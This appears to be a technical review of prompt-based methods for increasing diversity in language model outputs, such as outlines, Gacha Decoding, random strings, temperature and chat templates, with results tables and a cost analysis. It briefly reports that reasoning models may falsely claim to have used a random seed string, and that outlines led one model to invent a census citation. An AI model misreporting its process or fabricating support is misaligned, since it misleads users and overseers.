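The last term, H(Z|Y), is the part of the intent that a reader could not recover from the answer. Ahmed and colleagues argue that a higher intent temperature raises H(Z) and so adds variety. A higher answer temperature raises H(Y|Z), but it also raises H(Z|Y) because the answers drift away from their intents. But a higher intent temperature can also raise H(Z|Y) if the model ignores strange intents, so the equation doesn't guarantee an improvement.

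The method was tested on 182 programming problems with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which wrote a comment stating its intent before every few lines of code. The table shows the share of problems with at least one correct solution.

| Method | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling | 18.7% | 25.0% | 26.4% |
| Min-p | 18.7% | 25.8% | 28.0% |
| Intents | 16.5% | 27.6% | 30.2% |

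Individual solutions were less likely to be correct, but ten attempts per problem solved 55 problems, compared with 48 for direct sampling and 51 for min-p. This tradeoff is useful if software can test the solutions, but not if a user reads only the first one.

In one maths test, intents that summarised the next step raised accuracy from 60.0% to 70.5% with one attempt, but only from 71.3% to 73.5% with four. Most of that improvement seems to come from better reasoning rather than variety. Using the same temperature for both stages worked as well as using separate temperatures in maths, but separate temperatures did better for code, conversation and comments on news articles.

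The model still samples its plan token by token, so it can keep producing the same one. When Geng and colleagues sampled plans from GPT-OSS 120B at a temperature of 1.2, the Vendi score of the acceptable answers to chat requests rose only from 2.6 to 3.4 across 512 answers.

### Full outlines

Zhang and colleagues, in *Where You Inject Diversity Matters*, sort methods into three levels by what varies between prompts.

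| Level | What varies | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Direct sampling, higher temperature, Verbalized Sampling |
| 1 | Text with no information about the answer | Random strings, unrelated words |
| 2 | A specification of the answer | Outlines |

They write that no earlier general-purpose method works at Level 2, but Intent-Factored Generation comes close. The main difference is that they plan all the answers together, so that the plans differ from one another. They propose two ways of doing this.

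In Diverse Outline, the model writes 20 outlines in a single reply, each with four to six keywords for features such as tone, format, perspective and focus. The prompt allows any two outlines to share at most one keyword. The model then turns each outline into an answer in a separate call. This method applies list prompting to outlines, which are short enough that 20 fit easily in one reply.

In Keyword, the model lists four features that could vary and eight values for each, which allows 8⁴ = 4,096 combinations. Software picks the first combination at random, then repeatedly adds the one that differs most from its nearest match among those already chosen, until it has 20.

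The table shows how many different answers each method produced out of 20 on NoveltyBench.

| Method | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-4B | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Mistral Large 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling | 15.3 | 11.0 | 17.9 | 14.5 |
| Direct, T = 1.5 | – | 7.4 | 19.3 | – |
| Verbalized Sampling | 9.8 | 11.0 | 11.6 | 9.7 |
| Random strings | 4.7 | 6.0 | 11.2 | 9.8 |
| Keyword | 16.5 | 13.2 | 17.4 | 15.1 |
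| Diverse Outline | 16.8 | 13.9 | 18.0 | 15.7 |

Diverse Outline beat direct sampling in all four models, but always by fewer than three answers out of 20. Keyword beat direct sampling in three models and fell slightly behind it in DeepSeek-V3.2, where a higher temperature did better than either outline method. The high-temperature run for Qwen3-4B is not a fair test of temperature because it also used top-p at 0.9, which removes many of the rare tokens that a higher temperature makes more likely.

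The advantage looks much larger when a language model rates the answers' diversity from 1 to 10. On the same questions, GPT-5-mini scored 2.9 with direct sampling and more than 7 with Diverse Outline. The outlines specify tone, format and perspective, so two answers can look very different even if they give the same basic information.

For example, GPT-5-mini was asked for the single best first phone for a teenager. With direct sampling, it recommended the Google Pixel 7a all 20 times. With outlines, it answered as a parent who valued parental controls and chose an iPhone SE, as a repair technician who chose a rugged Samsung, and as an outdoor coach who chose a phone with a thermal camera. This range is useful to someone who wants ideas, but a user who receives only the coach's answer gets advice for a teenager who hikes, even though the user never mentioned hiking.

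Outlines can also lead a model to invent support for an unusual answer. When asked for a popular boy's name in Papua New Guinea, GPT-5-mini recommended "Johan" and cited a provincial census sample. The quality ratings covered coherence, relevance and overall quality, and the researchers did not report checking such claims.

### The transmission score

To measure how much of the variation in the prompts carries over to the answers, Zhang and colleagues define the transmission score

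T = I(Y;Z|X) / H(Z|X)

The numerator is the mutual information between the outline Z and the answer Y, and the denominator is the entropy of the outlines. Suppose a model receives one of four equally common outlines, which have an entropy of 2 bits. If a reader can always tell from the answer which outline the model received, T is 1. If the answer only narrows it down to two equally likely outlines, T is 0.5. If the answer doesn't depend on the outline, T is 0.

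The researchers estimated T for Qwen3-4B from the model's token probabilities, by comparing how likely an answer was given its own outline with how likely it was, on average, given ten other outlines.

| Task | Diverse Outline | Keyword | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday requests | 0.552 | 0.464 | 0.003 |
| NoveltyBench | 0.507 | 0.476 | 0.006 |
| Stories | 0.463 | 0.388 | 0.003 |
| Poems | 0.243 | 0.165 | 0.000 |
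| Arguments | 0.565 | 0.457 | 0.002 |

The strings had almost no effect on the answers. The outlines clearly affected them, but 0.552 is not the fraction of the outlines' information that survived, because the calculation divides each entropy by the length of the text, and answers are much longer than outlines. On everyday requests, the estimates imply about 3.2 bits per outline token and 1.74 shared bits per answer token. A 30-token outline would then share about 435 bits with a 250-token answer, which is impossible because the outline would contain only about 95.

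The likely cause is that ten other outlines are too few to estimate an answer's overall probability. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method overestimates the entropy of the answers, and that more outlines would reduce the error. The error disappears when the answers do not depend on the prompt's varying text, so the score can still distinguish a source that affects the answers from one that does not.

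Other experiments support the conclusion that differences between the outlines create the variety. Answers varied less when one outline was repeated and more when the outline changed. The researchers also forced the Keyword outlines to share values for one, two, three or all four features, and the similarity between answers rose roughly linearly with the number of shared values.

### Why do the random-string results conflict?

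Misaki and Akiba found that random strings increased variety on NoveltyBench, while Zhang and colleagues found that they reduced it in all four models. Several differences between the experiments could explain the conflicting results.

The most important factor is probably how well the model uses the string. Misaki and Akiba used DeepSeek-R1, which writes long chains of reasoning, while Zhang and colleagues measured transmission in a 4-billion-parameter model without a separate reasoning stage. Small models also struggled in Misaki and Akiba's tests. Using strings made a similar Qwen3-4B model worse at choosing evenly between two or three options, but helped a version with more reasoning training.

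This can't explain the result for GPT-5-mini, which is a reasoning model but had the largest drop, from 15.3 different answers to 4.7. Misaki and Akiba warn that reasoning models may claim they used the string when they didn't, unless they write out each step. That could have happened here, but neither study tested it.

The baselines also differed. Misaki and Akiba's main baseline used a temperature of 0.6, which left more room for improvement. Measured against their baseline at a temperature of 1, the setting Zhang and colleagues used, the gain shrinks from 1.5 answers out of eight to 0.6. Misaki and Akiba's baseline prompt also told the model to reason before answering, whereas Zhang and colleagues' direct sampling used the plain request. If reasoning first makes answers more alike, adding a string has to offset that effect before it shows any gain over a plain request.

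The effect of the strings also depends on the task. For poems, Zhang and colleagues found that strings raised the rated diversity in all four models, including from 1.9 to 4.2 in Mistral Large 3. But the embedding distance between the poems fell in three of the four models, so the improvement depends on the measure. The higher ratings fit the finding that DeepSeek-R1 used strings to fill in several details of a creative answer.

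Geng and colleagues ran a third comparison with reasoning models and random strings generated by software. On chat requests, the strings raised the Vendi score of acceptable answers from 1.8 to 2.9 in Claude Opus 4.8, but only from 1.9 to 2.1 in GPT-5.5. Random strings can therefore help a model that uses them properly, but the gain is unreliable and often small.

### Planning with dice

Geng and colleagues take the random choice away from the model altogether. In Gacha Decoding, named after machines that dispense random toys, the model lists the options and software picks one:

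1. The model decides which questions will shape the answer, without answering them. The main experiments used four questions for chat and stories, and six for image captions.
2. It lists at least 24 or 32 options for the first question.
3. A random number generator picks one, with equal chances for all.
4. The model sees the choice and lists options for the next question that are consistent with it. This repeats until every question has an answer.
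5. The model lists eight overall approaches, and the generator picks one.
6. In a new conversation, the model writes the answer from the request and all the choices.

The table uses a request for a story about a dog as its example. The first two settings come from Geng and colleagues, and the other entries are invented.

| Question | Some of the options | Random pick |
|---|---|---|
| Where is it set? | Modern suburbia, historical Japan, a space station | Historical Japan |
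| What is the dog's role? | Temple guard, fisherman's companion, smuggler's lookout | Smuggler's lookout |
| Who narrates? | The smuggler's daughter, a magistrate, the dog | A magistrate |
| How does it end? | An arrest, an escape, a bargain | A bargain |
| What is the approach? | A confession, a court record, a ghost story | A court record |

The model would then write a court record in which a magistrate explains a bargain with a smuggler whose dog kept watch. If the first pick had been modern suburbia, the later lists would have contained different roles and narrators. The probability of a plan is a product of conditional probabilities, as with ordinary text, but each step chooses an idea instead of a token. Four questions with 32 options each, combined with eight approaches, give about 8.4 million possible paths, though many would lead to similar stories.

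### How much variety do the dice add?

Geng and colleagues measured quality-gated diversity, which is the Vendi score of the answers that pass a quality threshold. To pass, an answer's quality score had to be at least 95% of the same model's average on the same request with direct sampling. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 4.8 with 256 answers per request.

| Method | Chat | Stories | Images |
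|---|---|---|---|
| Gacha Decoding | 13.1 | 11.8 | 10.0 |
| Plain lists | 7.9 | 5.7 | 6.8 |
| Random personas | 5.5 | 8.4 | 4.6 |
| Verbalized Sampling | 4.1 | 6.9 | 3.6 |
| Random strings | 2.9 | 6.1 | 4.1 |
| Direct sampling | 1.8 | 5.5 | 3.0 |

On chat requests, Gacha Decoding scored 7.1 times as high as direct sampling. The gain was smaller for stories (2.1 times) and images (3.4 times). Gacha Decoding also produced kinds of answers that the other methods missed. Given a prompt for a horror story about a Singapore apartment, it produced several in the second person ("You move into Block 114"), while the other methods produced none in 256 attempts.

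Plain lists came second for chat and images. With Qwen3.5-27B, they nearly tied with Gacha Decoding on chat, at 11.0 compared with 11.3 for 128 answers. They did badly on stories because writing eight full stories in one reply lowered their quality. Only 19% of Claude's listed stories passed the gate, compared with 98% of its Gacha Decoding stories.

The gate excludes bad answers from the score, but a user still has to find and discard them. About 20% of Claude's chat answers failed with Gacha Decoding, compared with 5% for direct sampling. For GPT-OSS 120B, the failure rate with Gacha Decoding was 36%. The story test may also favour the method. It measures variety in eight features, such as setting, narrator and tone. The prompts for every method named those features, and Gacha Decoding can decide them one at a time.

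A pilot study applied Gacha Decoding to protein design. GPT-5.5 wrote descriptions of proteins that might bind to medically important targets, and another model turned them into structures. Among the designs that passed a computer check for likely binding, those from Gacha Decoding had the most varied structures.

### Which parts of the method matter?

The researchers removed one part of the method at a time and measured the effect on Claude Opus 4.8, with 128 answers per request.

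| Version | Chat | Stories | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 10.6 | 10.1 | 8.2 |
| Model picks from its own list | 5.3 | 6.8 | 5.5 |
| Model makes each decision without a list | 5.7 | 7.5 | 5.5 |
| Software picks from a list of complete plans | 7.6 | 8.2 | 7.5 |
| Software makes each decision separately | 8.0 | 8.4 | 8.1 |

When the model chose "at random" from its own list, diversity on chat halved because the model favoured options near the middle. So listing options is not enough without an outside source of randomness.

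Basing each decision on the earlier ones helped with chat and stories but made almost no difference for images. Picking from a list of complete plans kept 72% to 92% of the full method's score. This version resembles Diverse Outline and is much simpler, since it needs only a list of plans and a call to write the answer.

The researchers also tested extreme randomness at the level of tokens by raising GPT-OSS 120B's temperature to 3 or 5 and keeping only the 10 or 20 most likely tokens at each step. Stories scored 9.4 with Gacha Decoding and 5.3 at a temperature of 1, but only 0.03 to 3.1 with these extreme settings, because so few passed the quality gate. The settings did less harm to chat and image captions, but those still scored at most 3.5 and 5.0, compared with 10.1 and 9.2 for Gacha Decoding.

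With greedy decoding, the model always takes the most likely token, so direct sampling would in principle give the same answer every time. Gacha Decoding still lost little variety because its randomness comes from outside the model. The table shows the scores for chat requests.

| Method and model | T = 1 | Greedy |
|---|---|---|
| Gacha Decoding, GPT-OSS 120B | 10.1 | 9.6 |
| Gacha Decoding, Qwen3.5-27B | 11.3 | 10.6 |
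| Plain lists, GPT-OSS 120B | 7.6 | 4.7 |
| Plain lists, Qwen3.5-27B | 11.0 | 5.3 |
| Random personas, GPT-OSS 120B | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Random personas, Qwen3.5-27B | 7.9 | 7.4 |

Personas also change the prompt from outside, so they kept most of their variety, while lists, which all start from the same prompt, lost much of theirs.

Geng and colleagues argue that Gacha Decoding should improve as models do, because it relies on their ability to follow instructions. They tested this on five Qwen3.5 models with 2 to 35 billion parameters. In all three domains, Gacha Decoding produced more diverse outputs with models that scored higher on an instruction-following test, and no other method improved consistently. For chat and images, direct sampling became less varied as the models became more capable. The result suggests that better models don't have to produce less varied answers, but five models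 from one family are limited evidence of a general trend.

### How many calls does it take?

Gacha Decoding makes seven calls to the model for each chat answer or story: one to plan the questions, four to list options, one to list approaches and one to write. It makes nine for an image caption. Geng and colleagues compared methods at equal numbers of answers, without matching the computation. To produce 256 chat answers, direct sampling uses 256 calls and Gacha Decoding uses 1,792, while asking for lists of 32 uses eight calls, each with a long reply.

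On chat requests with Claude Opus 4.8, about 55 answers from Gacha Decoding were as varied as 256 from plain lists. The 55 answers took about 385 calls, while the 256 took eight. Most of the 385 replies contained short options instead of full answers, so the difference in computation is smaller than the difference in calls. Still, the comparison does not show that Gacha Decoding produces more variety for the same amount of computation.

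## What happens when prompt edits and sampling settings are combined?

Gacha Decoding kept most of its variety under greedy decoding because its random choices came from outside the model. Most other prompt edits rely on the model's sampling, so a user may want to change the prompt and the temperature together. The combined effect can be larger or smaller than expected from their separate effects.

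### Additive, redundant and interfering effects

To measure how two changes interact, a study needs four conditions: neither change, each one alone, and both. Shur-Ofry, Horowitz-Amsalem and colleagues (2024), in *Growing a Tail*, ran all four on models from 2023 and early 2024, such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.3. They asked each model ten times to name three influential people from the nineteenth century. For the six models with adjustable settings, they raised the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0, added the words "Answer from diverse perspectives" after the question, or did both. The table shows the average share of women among the people named.

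| | Plain prompt | Diversity prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.3 | 17% | 25% |
| Temperature 1.0 | 21% | 30% |

The temperature alone added 4 percentage points and the prompt alone added 8, so the sum of the two would bring the share to 29%. That figure gives a way to classify the result:

- The effects are additive if the combined result is close to 29%.
- They are redundant if it is between 25% and 29%, because the second change then adds less than it would alone.
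- They interfere if it is below 25%, because the prompt would then do better without the higher temperature.
- They are more than additive if it is well above 29%.

The actual result was 30%, so the gains from combining the two changes are nearly additive. Each condition produced about 180 names across the six models, so the difference between 29% and 30% is about two names and is not meaningful.

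The result was different when the added words came before the question. The shares were then 17% at baseline, 21% with either change alone and 22% with both. If the two effects had simply added together, the share with both would have been 25%, so the changes look mostly redundant here. But the shortfall is only about five names, too few to show that the position of the words changes how they combine with temperature.

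### More different names than the sum predicts

The number of different answers grew faster than the share of women. The table shows counts for the prompt with the added words at the end, and the last column shows the baseline plus the two separate gains.

| Different answers | Baseline | Temperature 1.0 | Diversity prompt | Both | Sum of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical figures, per model (of 30) | 4.3 | 7.8 | 6.7 | 13.3 | 10.2 |
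| Cities worth visiting, per model (of 30) | 5.2 | 9.8 | 7.0 | 13.6 | 11.6 |
| Historical figures, six models pooled | 10 | 19 | 21 | 37 | 30 |
| Cities worth visiting, six models pooled | 14 | 30 | 21 | 41 | 37 |

Results for a third question, about good television series, followed the same pattern. Shur-Ofry and colleagues describe the combination as greater than the sum of its parts.

In these counts, the effects come closer to multiplying. For historical figures, the temperature change multiplied the count by 1.8 and the prompt change multiplied it by 1.6. Combining those factors gives about 12 different names per model, and the actual count was 13.3. For cities, the same calculation gives 13.2, and the actual count was 13.6. Entropy is the logarithm of an effective number of answers, so effects that multiply on a count add up on an entropy scale. Whether two changes are "additive" therefore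 depends partly on the measure.

The study's entropy figures can't settle the question, because the calculation adds a small count for every answer that any model produced in any condition. This inflates the entropy of the least varied sets. The baseline lists of cities contained 5.2 different cities on average, which limits their entropy to 2.4 bits, but the study reports 2.9.

A model with two possible answers shows why a prompt edit can make temperature more useful. The table gives the entropy in nats for three starting points.

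| Probabilities at T = 1 | Entropy at T = 1 | Entropy at T = 2 | Gain from temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.99% / 0.01% | 0.001 | 0.056 | 0.055 |
| 90% / 10% | 0.325 | 0.562 | 0.237 |
| 60% / 40% | 0.673 | 0.688 | 0.015 |

Doubling the temperature increases diversity most when the answer probabilities are moderately uneven. It has little effect when one answer has almost all the probability or when the answers are already close to even. If a prompt edit moves the model from one dominant answer to a moderately uneven distribution, the two changes together add more diversity than the sum of their separate gains. If the edit moves it from a moderately uneven distribution to a nearly even one, the two changes are largely redundant.

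The baseline temperature of 0.3 probably left the models near the first row. The study's "maximum" temperature was 1.0, which many of the experiments described earlier used as their ordinary setting. At that temperature, a diversity prompt raised the number of historical figures from 7.8 to 13.3, but the results do not show what happens at higher temperatures.

The extra names were also mostly familiar. Almost all the television series were still in English, with other languages reaching only 3% with both changes. The share of non-Western historical figures was 9% at baseline, 5% with the higher temperature, 7% with the prompt and 12% with both. It would be odd for two changes to reduce the share separately but increase it together, so the pattern is more likely to be noise than an interaction. Errors, such as naming Shakespeare as a nineteenth-century figure, stayed at 3% or less throughout.

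### Several models and a human comparison

Pooling the six models' answers added little variety at baseline. The roughly 180 names included only ten different historical figures, compared with 37 with both changes. Pooling multiplied the number of different figures by 2.3 at baseline and by 2.8 with both changes. Part of the gain from pooling comes from having six times as many answers as a single model gives, but the models also overlapped less with one another after the changes.

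For a human comparison, the researchers posted the questions on X and used the first ten replies to each. Of the 28 historical figures people named, 25 were different, as were 27 of the 30 cities. That is about twice the variety of a single model with both changes. The gap was smaller for television series. The pooled model answers included more distinct historical figures than the ten people's replies, but only with about six times as many answers.

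The gap may be somewhat exaggerated, because people replying in a public thread can see earlier answers and avoid repeating them, while a model can't see its answers from earlier calls. The ten people were also not a representative sample, but a broader sample would probably have been more varied, and later replies to the same posts did mostly contain new names.

### Verbalized Sampling and mixed languages

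Newer studies have combined temperature with two of the methods from earlier sections. Zhang and colleagues tested Verbalized Sampling, which asks for several answers with their probabilities, at six temperatures from 0.4 to 1.4. They generated poems with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, five per list, and compared the diversity and quality of poems from direct sampling, plain lists and Verbalized Sampling. In both models, Verbalized Sampling gave the best balance of diversity and quality, and changing the temperature improved that balance further. They report the same for top-p and min-p.

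The paper calls these gains "orthogonal" to temperature, which means that a user can benefit from both, not that the gains add up exactly. Testing whether they do would require comparing how much diversity the same rise in temperature adds under each prompt, but the paper compares whole curves of diversity against quality.

There is a good reason to expect the two to work together, since separate lists from the same prompt differ only through token sampling.

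Raising the temperature can also add to the diversity gained by varying the language in which a model thinks. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* tested Qwen3-8B at temperatures from 0.2 to 2.0, with 15 answers per question. Mixed thinking languages at a temperature of 1.0 produced about as many different answers as English thinking at 2.0. Raising the temperature above 1.0 with mixed languages increased the number further.

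Total entropy rose in this experiment, but that was not guaranteed. A higher temperature usually increases the variety within each language, but it can also blur the differences between languages, which reduces the mutual information.

Xu and Zhang report only diversity for this test, not quality. At a temperature of 2.0, garbled replies could count as new answers, so matching diversity scores may not mean equal numbers of usable answers. If garbled replies did raise the score at 2.0, mixed languages have a larger advantage than the scores suggest, because they reached the same diversity at a lower temperature, which is less likely to garble text.

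### Chat templates limit what temperature can do

Chat software wraps each request in a template that the user doesn't see. The template marks where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins, and sometimes includes a standard system message. Models are post-trained on the same format, so the template may prompt them to behave like a typical assistant. Yun, An and colleagues (2025) tested in *The Price of Format* whether removing the template makes answers more varied.

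The researchers compared the full template with the bare instruction in five post-trained models with up to 8 billion parameters. Six of the nine tasks involved completing stories, answering questions or writing sentences from given words, with 512 prompts per task and ten answers per prompt. The other three asked for a random news item, a travel destination or a book, 1,024 times each. They sampled at temperature 1.0 and top-p 0.9.

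The bare instruction produced more diverse output than the template in 41 of the 45 combinations of model and task. The table shows three of the tasks, with the template's diversity score first and the bare instruction's second. The score is average embedding distance for stories and entropy for the other two tasks.

| Model | Short stories | Travel destinations | Books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.19 → 0.38 | 1.31 → 2.50 | 1.49 → 4.03 |
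| Tulu 3 8B | 0.39 → 0.56 | 3.87 → 3.73 | 4.45 → 4.83 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.18 → 0.37 | 1.02 → 3.37 | 4.30 → 4.09 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.21 → 0.47 | 2.51 → 2.89 | 2.29 → 3.15 |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 0.26 → 0.37 | 1.65 → 3.23 | 2.61 → 4.34 |

To find out which part of the template matters, the researchers replaced its markers with meaningless ones, then tried plain labels for the user and the assistant. Both versions gave less variety than the bare instruction, so the effect doesn't depend only on the exact markers used in training. Anything that looks like a conversation seems to cause it.

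Yun and colleagues then varied the temperature. Raising it increased diversity with either format, but the gains were substantially smaller with the full template. The entropy of the next token over the first 50 steps of an answer was also consistently lower with the template. This fits the two-answer example, since the template moves the model closer to the first row of that table, where temperature has little effect. Removing the template and raising the temperature together should therefore increase diversity by more than the sum of their separate effects.

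Users of an ordinary chat window can't remove the template, but they can ask for creativity. The researchers tested this by adding an instruction to "be creative" inside the template, with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model.

| Task | Template | Template with "be creative" | Bare instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences from given words | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Explanatory questions | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
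| Factual questions | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| Stories from writing prompts | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| Short stories | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| Story endings | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.36 |
| News topics | 0.32 | 1.58 | 1.68 |
| Travel destinations | 2.10 | 3.51 | 3.13 |
| Books | 2.15 | 0.95 | 3.23 |

The instruction helped in eight of the nine tasks, and for travel it did better than the bare instruction. In the three story tasks, where creativity matters most, it recovered only 9% to 18% of the difference between the template and the bare instruction. It made the results worse for books, perhaps because the model tended to give the same "creative" recommendation, as Parikh found when asking for unusual fruit.

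Using the bare instruction lowered quality on most tests. Yun and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with the standard template and tested it with and without that template. Without it, accuracy on the GSM8K maths problems fell from 39% to 24% and the score on an instruction-following test fell from 31% to 16%, but the score on a coding test rose from 16% to 30%. On 805 general requests, a reward model picked the best of up to 32 answers, and the answers were better with the template at every sample size.

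The diversity scores include every response, good or bad, so some of the variety from the bare instruction may come from text that does not answer the request, as it does with base models.

### Varied prompts in competition maths

In creative tasks, an answer can be useful even if nobody else would give it. Variety can also help in maths competitions, where only one final answer is correct. Many systems solve the same problem several times and submit the most common answer, which works better if the attempts make different mistakes.

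Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, tested whether varying the prompt improves a vote among a model's answers to the same problem. The test was the third AI Mathematical Olympiad Progress Prize, a contest with 50 very hard problems, a five-hour limit and a single graphics processor. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b attempted each problem eight times, and the vote gave more weight to confident attempts. Nitarach added three prompts to the original, each suggesting a different strategy: starting with small cases, working backwards, or classifying the problem first.

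| Prompts for the eight attempts | Temperature | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| All original (average of 21 runs) | 1.0 | 39.3 |
| Five original, one of each other | 1.0 | 40 |
| Three original, five others | 1.0 | 40 |
| Two of each | 1.0 | 38 |
| All original | 0.5 | 38 |
| Two of each | 0.5 | 36 |

Nitarach concludes that a temperature of 1.0 already makes the attempts differ enough, so varied prompts are redundant at best and can do harm by replacing a good prompt with weaker ones. The comparison at 0.5 was meant to give varied prompts their best chance, because sampling adds less variety at lower temperatures, but the model still solved two fewer problems with them.

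These scores are too noisy to show harm. The 21 baseline runs ranged from 34 to 42 with a standard deviation of 1.7, and each of the other rows is a single run. The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 2.4, so a gap of two problems could easily be chance. The three mixes at a temperature of 1.0 also average 39.3, the same as the baseline. Another prompt, which told the model to write code first, scored 41, then 38 and 34 when Nitarach repeated the test. It would take about 45 runs of each version to detect a true difference of one problem 80% of the time. The results make a large benefit from varied prompts unlikely.

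### The vote-correlation estimate

Nitarach also tried to measure directly whether the attempts make the same mistakes. If N attempts have an average correlation of ρ, they are worth only

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

independent attempts. With eight attempts and a correlation of 0.3, the effective number is 2.6. Varied prompts could help by lowering ρ, but only if ρ is above zero to begin with.

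For each problem, the paper estimates the correlation from the number of correct attempts, c. With p = c/N as the share that are correct, the formula is

ρ = [c(c − 1) / (N(N − 1)) − p²] / [p(1 − p)]

The numerator is the chance that two attempts picked at random are both correct, minus p², which is what that chance would be if the attempts were independent. All 19 estimates were negative, and the paper cites this as evidence that varied prompts had no correlation left to remove.

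But the formula gives a negative number whatever the attempts do. Substituting c = pN into the numerator gives

p(pN − 1)/(N − 1) − p² = −p(1 − p)/(N − 1)

Dividing by p(1 − p) leaves −1/(N − 1), which depends only on the number of attempts, N. The estimate is always −0.5 for three attempts, −0.143 for eight and −0.067 for sixteen, which are the values the paper reports.

The formula fails because it uses the same few attempts to set the expected success rate and to look for departures from it. It also excludes problems where every attempt was right or every attempt was wrong, which are the clearest signs that attempts succeed and fail together. The calculation therefore doesn't support the claim that temperature had already removed the correlation. A useful estimate would compare attempts across many problems.

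According to an analysis by the contest's organisers, the model produced at least one correct answer in 20 attempts for about 45.5 of the 50 problems. The vote on eight attempts averaged 39.3. Some of that gap comes from the larger number of attempts, but some probably comes from correct answers losing the vote to a more common wrong answer.

More variety could even make this worse by splitting the votes for the correct answer. Variety is more useful when something can check the attempts, as in the programming tests by Ahmed and colleagues.

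### High temperatures in diffusion models

The clearest warning about combining changes comes from *Denoising Time Matters* (2026), which studies diffusion language models. These models start with a sequence of masked tokens and fill it in over many steps, instead of writing from left to right. The paper proposes a way to make their output more varied and compares it with several existing methods at different temperatures.

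One of these, "Diverse Prompt", masks 5% of the prompt and adds random noise to the numbers that represent it, according to its settings. This is closer to disturbing the prompt than to asking for diversity, and a user couldn't do it by typing. The table shows its effect on LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter model, with diversity measured as embedding distance and coherence rated by GPT-4o.

| Test | Plain, T = 0.8 | Disturbed, T = 0.8 | Plain, T = 1.5 | Disturbed, T = 1.5 |
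|---|---|---|---|---|
| NoveltyBench, diversity | 34.6 | 27.1 | 30.9 | 41.5 |
| Creative writing, diversity | 20.7 | 10.3 | 32.4 | 18.2 |
| Creative writing, coherence | 5.0 | 4.7 | 3.8 | 3.8 |

On NoveltyBench, the prompt edit and the sampling change each reduced diversity when used alone, but together they raised it well above the baseline. This is the largest positive interaction measured in any of these studies. However, *Denoising Time Matters* reports that quality fell substantially in this condition and that the temperature was near the highest at which the model can write stable text. Much of the added variety may therefore be incoherent.

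On creative writing, disturbing the prompt nearly halved diversity at both temperatures. Coherence fell at the higher temperature by about the same amount with or without the disturbance, which suggests that temperature caused the drop. The samples were small, with 100 prompts for NoveltyBench and 50 for creative writing, and the results may not apply to models that generate text from left to right.

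### What might separate the cases

These studies use different models, tasks and measures, so any general rule is inferred from only a few cases. The answers to two questions seem to explain most of the differences in their results.

The first is whether the answers already differ in the way that matters. At a temperature of 0.3, the older models kept naming the same few people, so either change could help a lot. In the maths contest, the attempts at a temperature of 1.0 were plausibly already trying different strategies, which would make varied prompts redundant, but nobody measured the strategies. A higher temperature can also vary the wording of a story without changing its plot, in which case a prompt that changes the plot would still add something.

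The second is whether the task has one right answer. Almost any new city helps when the task is to list cities. For a maths problem, a new final answer is usually wrong, and a new method helps only if it leads to the correct answer often enough to win the vote, or if there is a way to recognise the correct answer when it appears.

A direct test would run the same model on both kinds of task with all four combinations of prompt and temperature, repeat each combination several times, and count only the acceptable answers. It should also include more than two temperatures, because the two-answer example suggests that the two changes together can add more diversity than the sum of their separate effects when the temperature is low, but little more than either change alone when it is high.

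## When is prompted variety worth its cost?

Researchers often describe prompt edits as lightweight because they need no training. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, call Verbalized Sampling a "practical, lightweight solution". The description fits some methods better than others, and it usually leaves out the work of writing the prompts and checking the answers.

### What 20 stories cost

Suppose a user wants 20 stories of 800 tokens each. The table below uses the prices in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which are $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. The other inputs are assumptions:

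- Every instruction has 100 tokens and every outline has 30.
- The model writes 100 tokens per second, and calls that don't depend on each other run at the same time.
- The three languages are English (seven stories), Chinese (seven) and Japanese (six). Stories have 800 tokens in every language, and the same model translates 13 of them into English.
- In the last column, the model also spends 500 tokens per call on reasoning, at the output price.

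| Method | Calls | Input tokens | Output tokens | Wait | Cost | Cost with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling | 20 | 2,000 | 16,000 | 8 s | $0.82 | $1.32 |
| Lists of five | 4 | 400 | 16,000 | 40 s | $0.80 | $0.90 |
| Three languages | 33 | 13,700 | 26,400 | 16 s | $1.46 | $2.28 |
| Outlines | 21 | 2,700 | 16,600 | 14 s | $0.86 | $1.38 |

The wait excludes reasoning. A higher temperature would add nothing to the cost of direct sampling, where the service allows it.

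Lists and outlines are cheap by this measure. With lists, the model still has to write all 16,000 tokens of stories, but it needs only four rounds of reasoning. Lists are also the slowest method, because the model writes five stories one after another. Using three languages costs about 75% more than direct sampling, almost entirely because the model writes most of the stories twice. A cheaper model could do the translation.

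Gacha Decoding, which picks each part of a plan at random from a list, is much more expensive. It would take 140 calls for the same 20 stories. If each option is 10 tokens long and each overall approach is 20, those calls would use about 47,000 output tokens and about 100,000 input tokens. The input is that large because every turn resends the earlier lists. The total would be about $3.30, or $6.80 with reasoning.

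Counting only usable stories can change which method is cheapest. In tests by Geng and colleagues, 80% of the stories Claude Opus 4.8 wrote with direct sampling passed the quality threshold, compared with 19% from lists and 98% from Gacha Decoding. At those rates, and including reasoning, an acceptable story would cost about 8 cents with direct sampling, 24 cents with lists and 35 cents with Gacha Decoding. Those lists contained eight stories, and lists of five may lose less quality. For short answers to chat requests, 89% of the listed answers passed, so lists are more likely to save money there.

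### Designing and checking the prompts

For a small job, people's time costs far more than tokens. An 800-token story has about 600 words, so someone who reads 240 words a minute would need 50 minutes to check all 20 stories. At $30 an hour, that costs $25, more than ten times the cost of the most expensive method in the table.

Designing the prompts is a one-off cost. At the same wage, two hours spent writing and testing them adds $3 to each story in a set of 20, but 0.3 cents in a set of 20,000. A complicated method is therefore easier to justify for a product or a large dataset than for one afternoon's brainstorm.

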